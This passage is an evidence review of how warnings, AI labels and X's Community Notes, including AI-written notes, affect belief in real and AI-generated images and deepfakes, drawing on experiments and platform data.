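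Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed each of 1,018 Dutch adults one of ten images made with Grok, the AI model built into X. Five images exaggerated the effects of climate change, for example by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five supported false claims about immigration, for example by showing refugees camping in a public park. Some participants saw no notice. The others saw a notice that the photo was made with AI and that the claim in the post was misleading. The notice came from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other readers, and was otherwise identical.

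Without a notice, participants rated the image's credibility at 3.72 out of 7 and their belief in the claim at 3.07. With the readers' note, which imitated X's Community Notes, the averages were 3.33 and 2.69. Those for the AI label and the fact-check label fell in between. Ratings were lower with all three notices, as intended, but the differences among the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

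The readers' note did better on immigration, where it reduced belief in the false claims from 3.31 to 2.56, a statistically significant drop of 0.37 standard deviations. The image's credibility fell from 3.75 to 3.21, but that drop was just short of significance. The effect on credibility was greatest among people with strong anti-immigration views, who had found the images more credible to begin with. None of the notices had a significant effect on the climate images in the main analysis. Because the researchers ran many comparisons across topics and notices, the immigration result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

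Participants probably paid attention to most of the notices. They had to look at the post for at least 12 seconds, and those who saw a notice were much more likely to remember its source. A comment in a long thread would get less attention. The researchers also used a pretest to remove the most convincing images along with the obvious fakes, so the experiment left out the images for which a warning would matter most.

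The notices described the image as synthetic and the claim as misleading, so it is impossible to tell which statement changed people's minds. Weikmann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labels describing only how an image was made reduce belief less than labels describing the content as false or misleading. If comments work the same way, "this is AI" will do less to correct a false claim than "this is AI, and no refugees are camping in that park".

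Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, measured a much larger change. They showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real ones. Participants then saw each headline again with a statement that it was true or false. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 on a 0-to-10 scale. More realistic pictures had initially made people more likely to believe the false headlines, but did not make the corrections less effective.

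That drop is probably close to the most a single correction could achieve. The statements came from the researchers and left no room for doubt, whereas a commenter may be mistaken. When participants rated the headlines the second time, they also saw them without the pictures and had been told to use what they had just learned. Some belief in the false headlines remained even then.

The same study has a more useful result for people who write warnings: participants who assessed the pictures first believed the false headlines slightly less. Before giving their first belief ratings, the 212 participants rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for the headline. Their belief in the false headlines was 4.14, compared with 4.41 for another 150 people who skipped this step. Belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups.

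So close inspection seems to have helped readers tell real pictures from fake ones, while the objections in the news experiments lowered belief in both true and false posts. A comment such as "Look at the arms" might therefore do less harm than "It's fake" when the commenter is wrong, because readers who inspect a real picture may find nothing to support the warning. But the difference was small, and Guo and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

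### Harm from fakes that viewers recognise

Some effects of a deepfake do not depend on whether viewers believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech.

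In both countries, participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. The videos did not change participants' wider political views. Americans who watched the Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

The fact-checks make it less likely that these averages hide a minority who believed the video and caused the whole drop in the politician's reputation. Some participants read a point-by-point refutation straight after the video, which made them even less likely to think it was real but did not restore their opinion of the politician. If the drop had come only from people who were fooled, a correction that reduced belief should have reversed at least some of it.

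A warning can therefore expose a deepfake and still leave the deepfake's target worse off. Advice on how to spot fabricated news had almost no effect when given before the video, so an earlier warning might not have prevented the damage either. However, general advice is weaker than a statement that this particular video is fake.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the experiment, less than a week later. The 2021 experiment used voice actors and videos with small visual flaws, and the invented statements were wildly out of character. A more plausible deepfake might fool more people and have longer-lasting effects. During an election campaign, viewers might also see the same clip several times. Among the American participants, a second viewing made the damage to Pelosi's reputation worse without making the video more believable, so people who repost a deepfake to expose it may add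 to the harm.

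## When the warning is wrong: real footage called AI-generated

In the experiments with news posts, readers lowered their belief about as much after a mistaken objection as after a correct one. The benefit of warnings therefore depends on how often people raise them against real footage. Because most images are real, even a small false-alarm rate produces many mistaken warnings.

### Why a few false alarms matter so much

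Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images are synthetic, and that warners flag 70% of the synthetic images and 5% of the real ones. They post 35 correct warnings and about 48 false ones, so only about 42% of their warnings are right. The assumed 5% error rate is lower than the rates in the detection studies compared earlier, where participants wrongly flagged between 14% and 40% of real items.

Halving the false alarms would raise the share of correct warnings more than catching every fake would. If the warners caught all 50 fakes, 51% of their warnings would be right, compared with 60% if they still missed 15 fakes but halved their false alarms.

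The table shows how the result changes as synthetic images become more common. The last column gives the result for less careful warners, who flag 20% of real images.

| Synthetic images per 1,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Warnings that are right, less careful warners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | about 50 | 12% | 3% |
| 50 | 35 | about 48 | 42% | 16% |
| 200 | 140 | 40 | 78% | 47% |
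| 500 | 350 | 25 | 93% | 78% |

A warning from the careful group is more likely to be right than wrong once about 7% of images are synthetic. For the less careful group, the threshold is 22%. The same comment is therefore more credible on a page full of sentimental AI pictures than under a news agency's photographs. For the same reason, warnings will become more trustworthy as synthetic media spreads, even if the people who post them get no better at spotting it.

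Nobody knows the share of synthetic images in a typical feed. The News Literacy Project catalogued nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US presidential election and linked only 6% to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). Because that figure covers only misinformation, the synthetic share of all election images was presumably lower, though it is probably higher now.

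Teaching people to look for fakes does not necessarily make their warnings more reliable. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) analyzed how 1,112 Americans judged 15 images, ten of them synthetic. Some participants had a short lesson first. Those who had no lesson caught 61.3% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the real ones. Those given written tips about errors such as merged fingers and impossible shadows caught 68.8% and wrongly flagged 17.0%. For those given the same tips with example pictures, the rates were 74.3% and 20.0%.

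People who saw the illustrated tips caught the most fakes, but they were 3.7 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image, compared with 3.8 times for people without a lesson and 4.0 times for those with written tips. In a feed with 50 fakes per 1,000 images, the illustrated tips would help a person catch six or seven more fakes but would also lead them to flag about 38 more real images.

The rise in false alarms may be due to chance. Geissler and colleagues conclude that no lesson made people more sceptical of real images, but their test could not rule out an increase of up to nine percentage points with the illustrated tips. Two weeks later, the improvement in catching fakes was no longer significant either.

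### Real images that people take for AI

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, coded a random sample of 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the 2024 US election and mentioned AI (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024, *Disconnected from reality*). Users who judged whether something was authentic were wrong 52% of the time, and they called real content AI-generated more often than they mistook AI-generated content for real.

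PetaPixel reported this as a finding about social media users in general, but a sample of posts that mention AI cannot support that. Someone who mistakes a synthetic picture for a real one usually has no reason to mention AI, so the sample would have missed most mistakes of that kind. Such posts are still the right ones to study for judging warnings, and a great many of them were wrong.

Some false alarms came with apparent evidence. One X user claimed that a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated and posted a screenshot of a detection tool that put the probability at 92%. The post drew 1.7 million impressions, but fact-checkers found that the photograph was authentic. Other users said that the hands, arms and shadows looked suspicious. A comment such as "Look at the arms" may therefore be less reliable than it seemed, because people who already suspect a fake can find apparent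 flaws in an ordinary photograph.

Another user posted a video that seemed to show a detector giving a 98% probability that a phone call from Joe Biden to Harris was AI-generated. The company behind the detector said the user had run a different clip through it. Readers cannot tell from a screen recording which file someone uploaded.

People seem more likely to mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one when its subject is unfamiliar. de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, showed 255 engineering students pairs of pictures of cars or buildings and gave them five seconds to pick out the synthetic one. The students were right 91% of the time when the synthetic picture showed a futuristic design and the real one an ordinary design, but only 55% of the time when the real picture was the futuristic one. People who assume that strange things are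 artificial will make the same mistake about the same pictures, so three warnings under a photograph of an unusual building may be little better evidence than one.

A false alarm can also harm the person accused of faking the content. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfakes that showed high-school cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022, *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*).

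### General warnings about deepfakes

News reports often warn people that convincing deepfakes exist, without saying that any particular video is one. Ternovski and colleagues tested such a message in two experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. About half of each group also saw a message above the video warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said.

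The message raised participants' belief that they were watching a deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when the video was fake, and by 0.73 points when it was real. The difference between the two effects was not significant. The message made people more suspicious but did not help them tell the two versions apart.

The second experiment used only real footage from 2002, in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. It covered 1,925 people who knew his party and so might have found the promise surprising. Of those who saw the warning, 34.6% agreed that the footage was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't see it. Those who saw the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so it led some of them to lose a true belief about his record.

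The first experiment is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because half of its videos were fake and participants could not tell which, so the best answer was "unsure". Without the message, people who saw the deepfake leaned towards thinking it was real, at −0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3. The message moved them to 0.1, almost exactly the midpoint. The Romney experiment is clearer evidence of harm, although participants read the message immediately before the video, and its effect may fade if people see the video days later.

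A newer test gave a different result. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a video in which a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make the real version seem more fake; if anything, ratings moved slightly the other way, though each group had only 39 people. But the warning reduced belief in the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants apparently gave the recording less weight as evidence without deciding that it was fake, and ratings of fakeness alone would not have shown this. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether.

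The researchers also told some participants, falsely, that the real video was a deepfake. This resembles one person's mistaken warning, except that it looked like an official notice and there was no crowd to contradict it. The false notice raised the video's average fakeness rating to 0.97, compared with −0.18 among people who had seen the general warning.

In a later experiment, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat in a video that was either real or AI-generated. A false notice on the real version barely changed its rating (−0.39, against −0.60 with no notice), while the AI-generated version was rated 0.76 with a true notice. Most people who then called the AI-generated version fake pointed to something in the video itself, so they seem to have checked the notice against what they saw. But *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that warnings did not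 enable people to spot the irregularities for themselves, and suggests that successful warnings may depend on trust in whoever issues them.

### The liar's dividend

A public figure can exploit this uncertainty by calling real evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". In September 2025, for example, Donald Trump said that a video of a bag falling from an upstairs White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already told reporters it showed a contractor at work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

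*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 Americans to measure how much politicians benefit from calling a real scandal misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response from the politician. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading misinformation.

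When participants had read about the scandal in text, both responses raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that also tested video. In the first of those experiments, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising.

When participants had watched the scandal on video, three of the four comparisons showed no significant benefit. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The same response had shown no significant benefit in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling after the 2022 elections or greater familiarity with deepfakes may explain the change, but the two samples also came from different survey companies.

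These politicians may not have gained by making people doubt the evidence. The false claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and the researchers describe them only as "at least as effective" as a simple denial that did not mention misinformation. Some participants may have wanted a reason to keep supporting the politician, and any denial would have provided one. According to a summary of Schiff and colleagues' work, fact-checking eliminated the gain in another of their experiments.

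The reassuring result for video is also old, since both experiments took place before generators such as Veo 3 could produce clips that more than half of viewers fail to recognise as AI-generated. A politician's claim that real footage is a deepfake is more plausible now than it was in 2022.

Readers can still treat such a claim differently from a stranger's warning, even if the words are the same. Suppose a politician would disown 95% of fake videos that made him look bad, but also 70% of real ones. His denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so it should barely change anyone's mind about whether a video is fake. If he would disown every damaging video, his denial is no evidence, and neither is its repetition by supporters who haven't examined the footage.

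### How AI labels affect belief in true claims

Correctly saying that an image is AI-generated can also mislead readers if they take it as a verdict on the claim the image illustrates. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, not counting attention checks. Half the posts had photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half of each kind made a true claim. Some participants saw labels on the AI-generated images, and others saw no labels.

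The labels helped people reject false claims paired with AI-generated images, raising accuracy from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims paired with such images, and more likely to believe false claims paired with ordinary photographs. Participants may have taken a missing label as a sign that a claim was true. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on a standard measure, where zero means no ability to tell them apart, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

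A third group, which saw some wrong labels, was more likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images, apparently because some of those images had no label. Wrong labels on photographs had no significant effect, but only a third of the photographs had one, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

If comments work like labels, a correct warning in the comments on one picture may make the next picture seem more authentic, including when the next one is a real photograph with a false caption. This matters because most of the election misinformation the News Literacy Project catalogued had no known link to generative AI.

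The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated short science posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Labeling the posts as AI-generated made accurate ones less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that some readers regard machines as objective, and that this helps a plain false claim more than a careful explanation. In Höltervennhoff's experiment, by contrast, labels on images reduced belief in the false claims beside them, though both experiments found that labels made true content less credible.

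People whose work is wrongly labelled have their own reasons to object. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording may cause less offence, but it gives readers less information.

### How much scepticism is justified

People should become more suspicious as synthetic media spreads, up to a point. If the share of synthetic images in a feed rises from 5% to 20%, the odds that any given image is synthetic rise almost fivefold, and a sensible viewer will take that into account before looking at the image. More suspicion also makes sense when being fooled would do much more harm than wrongly doubting something real, as when a caller who sounds like a relative asks for money.

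But a general rise in suspicion does not help anyone tell real items from synthetic ones. If 50 of 1,000 images are synthetic, a person who believes every image is right 950 times, and a person who doubts every image is right 50 times. A third person, who flags 70% of the synthetic images and 5% of the real ones, is right about 938 times. The third person is slightly less accurate overall than the one who believes everything, but is the only one of the three who can tell synthetic images from real ones.

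Discernment avoids this problem. The third person is 65 percentage points more likely to believe a real image than a synthetic one, while the gap for each of the other two is zero. If most images in the feed were synthetic, the person who doubts everything would be the more accurate of those two but would still have no discernment. If Ternovski and colleagues had tested only the deepfake, greater suspicion would have looked like better judgment.

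People with high discernment can still give unreliable warnings. In Geissler's experiment, the illustrated tips raised discernment from about 45 to 54 percentage points, but warnings from the people who saw them were no more reliable than before. Discernment is the right measure of whether a lesson or label has helped viewers judge for themselves, but not of how far to trust a particular warning.

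General suspicion is also likely to become selective, because people's doubts tend to follow their politics, as Mohamed found in Sudan. In ISD's sample, 31% of the posts that wrongly called something AI-generated also accused a political party or group of using AI more broadly. People who doubt only the other side's footage will catch some fakes. If they earn praise or money for each one and lose nothing for a false alarm, they have an incentive to keep flagging whatever they dislike.

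## How a platform turns one user's warning into a public notice

A notice on the post would reach people who never open the comments, but the platform has to decide which warnings deserve one. X's Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, uses a method called bridging. It ranks each note by whether people who usually disagree both find it helpful. If X simply counted votes, people who doubt only the other side's footage could get a false alarm displayed by outnumbering everyone else.

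### From draft to display

Any user can request a note on a post, but only enrolled contributors can write one. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual status. A note is a few sentences long, usually with a link to a source. At first X shows it only to other contributors, who rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

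Each note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and can then become "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows it to everyone only if it becomes "Helpful". In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to become "Helpful" and at least five to become "Not Helpful", according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system. The status can still change afterwards. The journalism magazine CJR describes a note that lost its "Helpful" status after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote it down.

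### How bridging scores a note

The scoring algorithm tries to predict every rating that contributors have given, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. An online explainer, *Community Notes by X*, describes the prediction as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all of these values from the ratings, and X does not ask raters about their politics. People who tend to like the same notes therefore get similar viewpoint values, and the resulting scale closely follows the political left and right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). When raters like a note because it suits their side, the viewpoint term accounts for their approval. The helpfulness term captures the remaining approval, and X displays the note if that term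 passes a set threshold.

Suppose that 90 of 100 raters belong to one camp and ten to another. Note A pleases 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second, while note B pleases 70% of both. To keep the arithmetic simple, give the first camp a viewpoint of +1 and the second −1, set the overall mean at 0.5 and assume that everyone is equally lenient. For note A, the two predictions must then satisfy:

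0.5 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 0.9

0.5 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0.1

The only solution is a helpfulness of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.4. The same calculation for note B gives a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.

| | First camp (90 raters) | Second camp (10 raters) | Raw vote | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

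Bridging favours note B, although a majority vote would favour note A. The bridging calculation does not depend on the size of each camp, so the first camp could not make note A win by recruiting another thousand raters.

The example depends on placing zero midway between the camps. If zero were at the average rater, who is much closer to the larger camp, the helpfulness terms would reproduce the raw vote and note A would win. The real algorithm estimates where everyone stands, so its zero may not fall exactly midway. As a further safeguard, X uses a filter that holds back any note whose early support comes overwhelmingly from one side, even if most raters liked it. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of seven months of data, describes this filter.

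The algorithm also pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, and only a large number of ratings can overcome this. A note with 12 good ratings therefore scores lower than an equally good note with 120. This protects readers from verdicts based on a few ratings, but it also makes a warning less likely to become public if it arrives late or concerns a post few contributors have seen.

### Accurate warnings that only one camp accepts

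The formula does not measure whether a note is true. Suppose a deepfake shows a candidate insulting voters, and a contributor writes a note correctly saying that AI made it. If 95% of her supporters rate the note helpful but only 20% of her opponents do, its helpfulness, calculated as in the example above, would be 0.075, well below note B's. The warning would stay hidden from everyone who isn't a contributor, including the opponents who most needed to see it.

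This obstacle has already stopped notes about election rumours. Renée DiResta, a researcher who has studied several election cycles, describes one case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Right-wing influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the claim, and both people and AI systems wrote notes about it, but none of the notes cleared the rating process. The claim rested on a real screenshot of changing vote totals, not a deepfake, but a correct note about a political deepfake would need the same agreement among raters.

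The same bridging rule also keeps false alarms off posts, but they can still spread. In October 2025 an AI system drafted a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston came from 2017. The footage was genuine and recent, and X never displayed the note. But contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

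Agreement between opposing camps is good evidence that a note isn't a partisan mistake, because the two sides are unlikely to share the same partisan errors. It is much weaker evidence against mistakes unrelated to politics. If a real photograph of a strange building looks artificial to nearly everyone, raters from both camps may approve a note that calls it AI-generated. A correct note on the quadruplets' birthday picture should pass easily, since neither camp has a reason to defend the picture, but someone would still have to write the note and at least ten contributors would have to rate it.

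### How AI-generated posts fare

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of notes on visual misinformation. Its dataset, CONVEX, contains more than 150,000 post-and-note pairs from January 2021 to January 2026. The researchers started with about 1.8 million notes flagging a post as misleading and used keywords to find those about images or videos. They then sorted the posts into three groups: authentic media with a misleading caption, digitally edited media and AI-generated media.

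The table shows the median time to the first note, the share of posts on which at least one note received a verdict, and how often notes were rated "Helpful".

| Material | Time to first note | Posts with a verdict | Notes rated "Helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| Edited videos | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 81.4% |
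| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Edited images | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 69.4% |

AI-generated videos received their first note about two hours later than miscaptioned ones, but raters then agreed about them more often. The delay was similar for images, but the advantage in rater agreement nearly disappeared, and raters agreed about AI-generated and edited images at nearly the same rate.

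The 36.2% includes notes judged "Not Helpful", so it is not the share of AI-generated videos that received a public notice. The last column seems to cover only notes with a verdict, since about nine in ten notes on X never become "Helpful". If so, multiplying the two columns gives a rough display rate of 29% for AI-generated videos and 21% for miscaptioned ones, compared with 21% for AI-generated images and 19% for miscaptioned ones. Even among AI-generated videos, which have the highest rate, about seven in ten posts with a note would have carried no public warning.

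The times in the table also run only to the first draft of a note. In R Street's data, notes that reached a verdict typically took another six hours or so. Medians do not add up exactly, but a displayed note on an AI-generated video would often have appeared well over half a day after the post. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of image posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts. AI-generated posts attracted likes more than replies or reposts, which may help explain why first drafts were slow to appear, since doubters have less chance to find each other in a thread with little discussion.

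Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more readily about AI-generated content because it contains visible flaws that anyone can check once a note points them out. That does not explain why the advantage is much smaller for images, which also contain such flaws. Perhaps AI-generated videos are less politically divisive than falsely captioned real footage of wars and protests, but the study did not compare what the videos were about.

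The dataset has two larger limitations. It contains only posts that somebody flagged, so it omits any fake that fooled every contributor, for which the delay never ends. The researchers also categorized posts partly from the notes, using keywords in the note and the judgment of an AI model that saw the post, the media and the note together. An authentic picture could therefore count as AI-generated if a contributor wrongly called it that. When the researchers checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with the label for 91% of the AI-generated images and 87% of the videos. This suggests that the sorting worked, but it does not establish that the notes were right.

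### Why most notes never appear

R Street counted 423,915 notes of all kinds between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed about 10% of them, raters rejected 4%, and 79% remained at "Needs More Ratings". The rest were too recent to have a status. So even when a contributor writes a correct warning, people outside the program typically never see it.

Many notes stay undecided because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of being displayed, whatever their quality. The other 46% had enough ratings, but the raters didn't agree enough.

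R Street estimates that raters could roughly double the number of displayed AI-written notes by reviewing 7,040 that had received too little attention. The estimate optimistically assumes that these notes would succeed as often as notes that already had a verdict. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, Miller and colleagues found that 10.4% were "Helpful" and 9.0% "Not Helpful". The other four-fifths were still undecided despite having at least ten ratings. More raters would help, but many notes would stay hidden because the raters disagreed.

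The number of human writers is also limited. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote at least one note a month during 2024. The most prolific 1% of them wrote almost a third of all "Helpful" notes.

### AI systems that write notes

X accepted the first official AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can connect their own systems, which receive lists of posts that users have questioned, research those posts and submit notes. Contributors see a label marking each note as AI-written and rate it like any other.

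This arrangement gives a single user a new way to start the process. A reply such as "@grok is this true?", addressed to X's AI model Grok, can put a post on the largest of four lists that AI writers work from. A formal request for a note moves the post to a smaller list, and several requests move it further. Posts reach the largest list sooner because it requires the least, at a median age of about three hours compared with ten for the smallest.

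Few of these doubts become notices. Over four weeks in June 2026, about 683,000 posts entered the largest list. X's own AI writer drafted notes for about 77,000 of them and submitted notes on about 9,000, and 946 of those posts ended up with a displayed note. That is roughly one in 720 of the listed posts, although some of the others may have received notes from people, from other AI systems or through the smaller lists. Many of the questions were probably idle or mistaken, so the low rate alone doesn't show that the system is failing.

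Developers of AI note writers have a strong incentive to avoid unpopular notes. X lets an AI writer submit 50 notes a day if its "Helpful" notes exceed its "Not Helpful" ones by 10% of the total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. X's own AI writer also deletes its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, though it could also remove an accurate but divisive warning before contributors with opposing views have seen it.

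R Street found that AI writers' share of submitted notes grew from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Indicator described their operators at the time as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta reported in October that X itself ran the six dominant writers. Miller and colleagues report that in June, X's own system, which uses versions of Grok, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed.

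X has also begun asking people to refine notes that AI systems propose, according to Indicator. This makes authorship harder to count, so Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, a dashboard launched to follow the change, counts notes written by AI alone together with those written jointly by AI and people.

### Are AI-written notes better?

In R Street's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of those counted as human-written. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of the AI-written ones and 68.5% of the human-written ones were rated "Helpful". The human-written group includes notes from unofficial bots, so the figures don't strictly compare machines with people. CJR found one account that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, nearly all warning about deceptive websites.

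Li and Bakker's field test gave a different result. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.1%, against 18.0% of the human-written ones), but raters preferred them. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher. The gap was smaller among raters nearer the political extremes, especially on the right.

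Timing explains most of this. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. When a post had both kinds of note, the human-written one came first 66% of the time. AI-written notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human-written notes, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI-written notes scored slightly higher than the human-written ones.

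The AI writers' choice of posts probably explains much of R Street's twofold gap. Li and Bakker's human writers, who worked on posts that many users had already flagged, did twice as well as R Street's. X has since opened larger and faster lists, and its own writer now submits the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both submit one.

Li and Bakker's writer had its clearest advantages on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. A false medical claim usually has an authoritative source to contradict it, but a newly generated picture may have no original to link to. X's writer faces a similar difficulty because one of its checks compares the post's media with screenshots of the sources the note cites.

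R Street found that AI writers tagged 39.4% of their notes "manipulated media", compared with 13.3% for people, and attributed the difference to AI's natural advantage in detecting altered images. The tag shows only what the writer alleged. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they consider misleading, so they cannot defend an authentic picture that other users are calling fake. When raters rejected AI-written notes, their most common reason was that the post had not needed one, given in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human-written notes.

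### Notes that cite AI as evidence

Human contributors use AI too. In the CONVEX data, about 9% of notes on AI-generated images and 12% of those on AI-generated videos mentioned a particular AI model. Grok accounted for 47% of these mentions for images and 39% for videos. Some notes named the model that had supposedly made the picture, but others linked to a Grok reply or a ChatGPT conversation as proof that the post was synthetic.

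Chrysidis and colleagues tested such proof by giving six systems about 21,700 images from the dataset, half labelled AI-generated and half authentic but miscaptioned. Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 52.3% of the AI-generated images and 21.2% of the authentic ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The ratio was about 3.7 for GPT-5-mini and between 1.7 and 1.9 for three specialised detectors. A note that relies on a verdict from Grok 4.1 Fast is therefore about as informative as the opinion of one of Liang's reviewers of crisis footage, although the link makes it look like independent proof.

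The systems also did worse on newer images. Grok's hit rate fell from 61% on images from early 2023 to 46% on those from late 2025, while its false-alarm rate barely changed. Stronger models were available in 2026, and the systems tested judged each image without searching for its source, whereas a contributor or an AI note writer can search for it. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since they come partly from notes.

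A user may now ask Grok about a picture, a Grok-based writer may draft the note, and a rater may consult Grok before approving the note. If Grok misjudges the picture, all three can repeat the same mistake, as in the cascade model where everyone sees the same AI verdict.

### Reporting a post to the platform

A user can also report a post privately. A report does not need agreement from other users, but it has an effect only if the platform reviews it. Other users cannot see the report, so it does not encourage anyone else who doubts the post or inform later readers.

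In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video of a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The video was a deepfake, and on close inspection the sound did not quite match her face. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed the post, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, took up the case after the other person appealed to it. Meta examined the video only then, and concluded that it broke no rules and did not merit an AI label.

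The Board overturned that decision on 17 September 2026, ten months after the video appeared. A majority held that Meta should have removed the video as hate speech against refugees. The majority also concluded that if the video had not been hate speech, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred a milder label. Others favoured removal, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

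The councillor knew better than anyone what she had said, so her report deserved more attention than a stranger's hunch. Meta could not have taken her word as proof, because politicians sometimes disown real footage, as research on the liar's dividend illustrates. But a reviewer could have compared the sound with her lip movements in a few minutes. *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board called Meta's rules on labelling deepfakes inadequate and asked the company to prioritise AI content when users report it.

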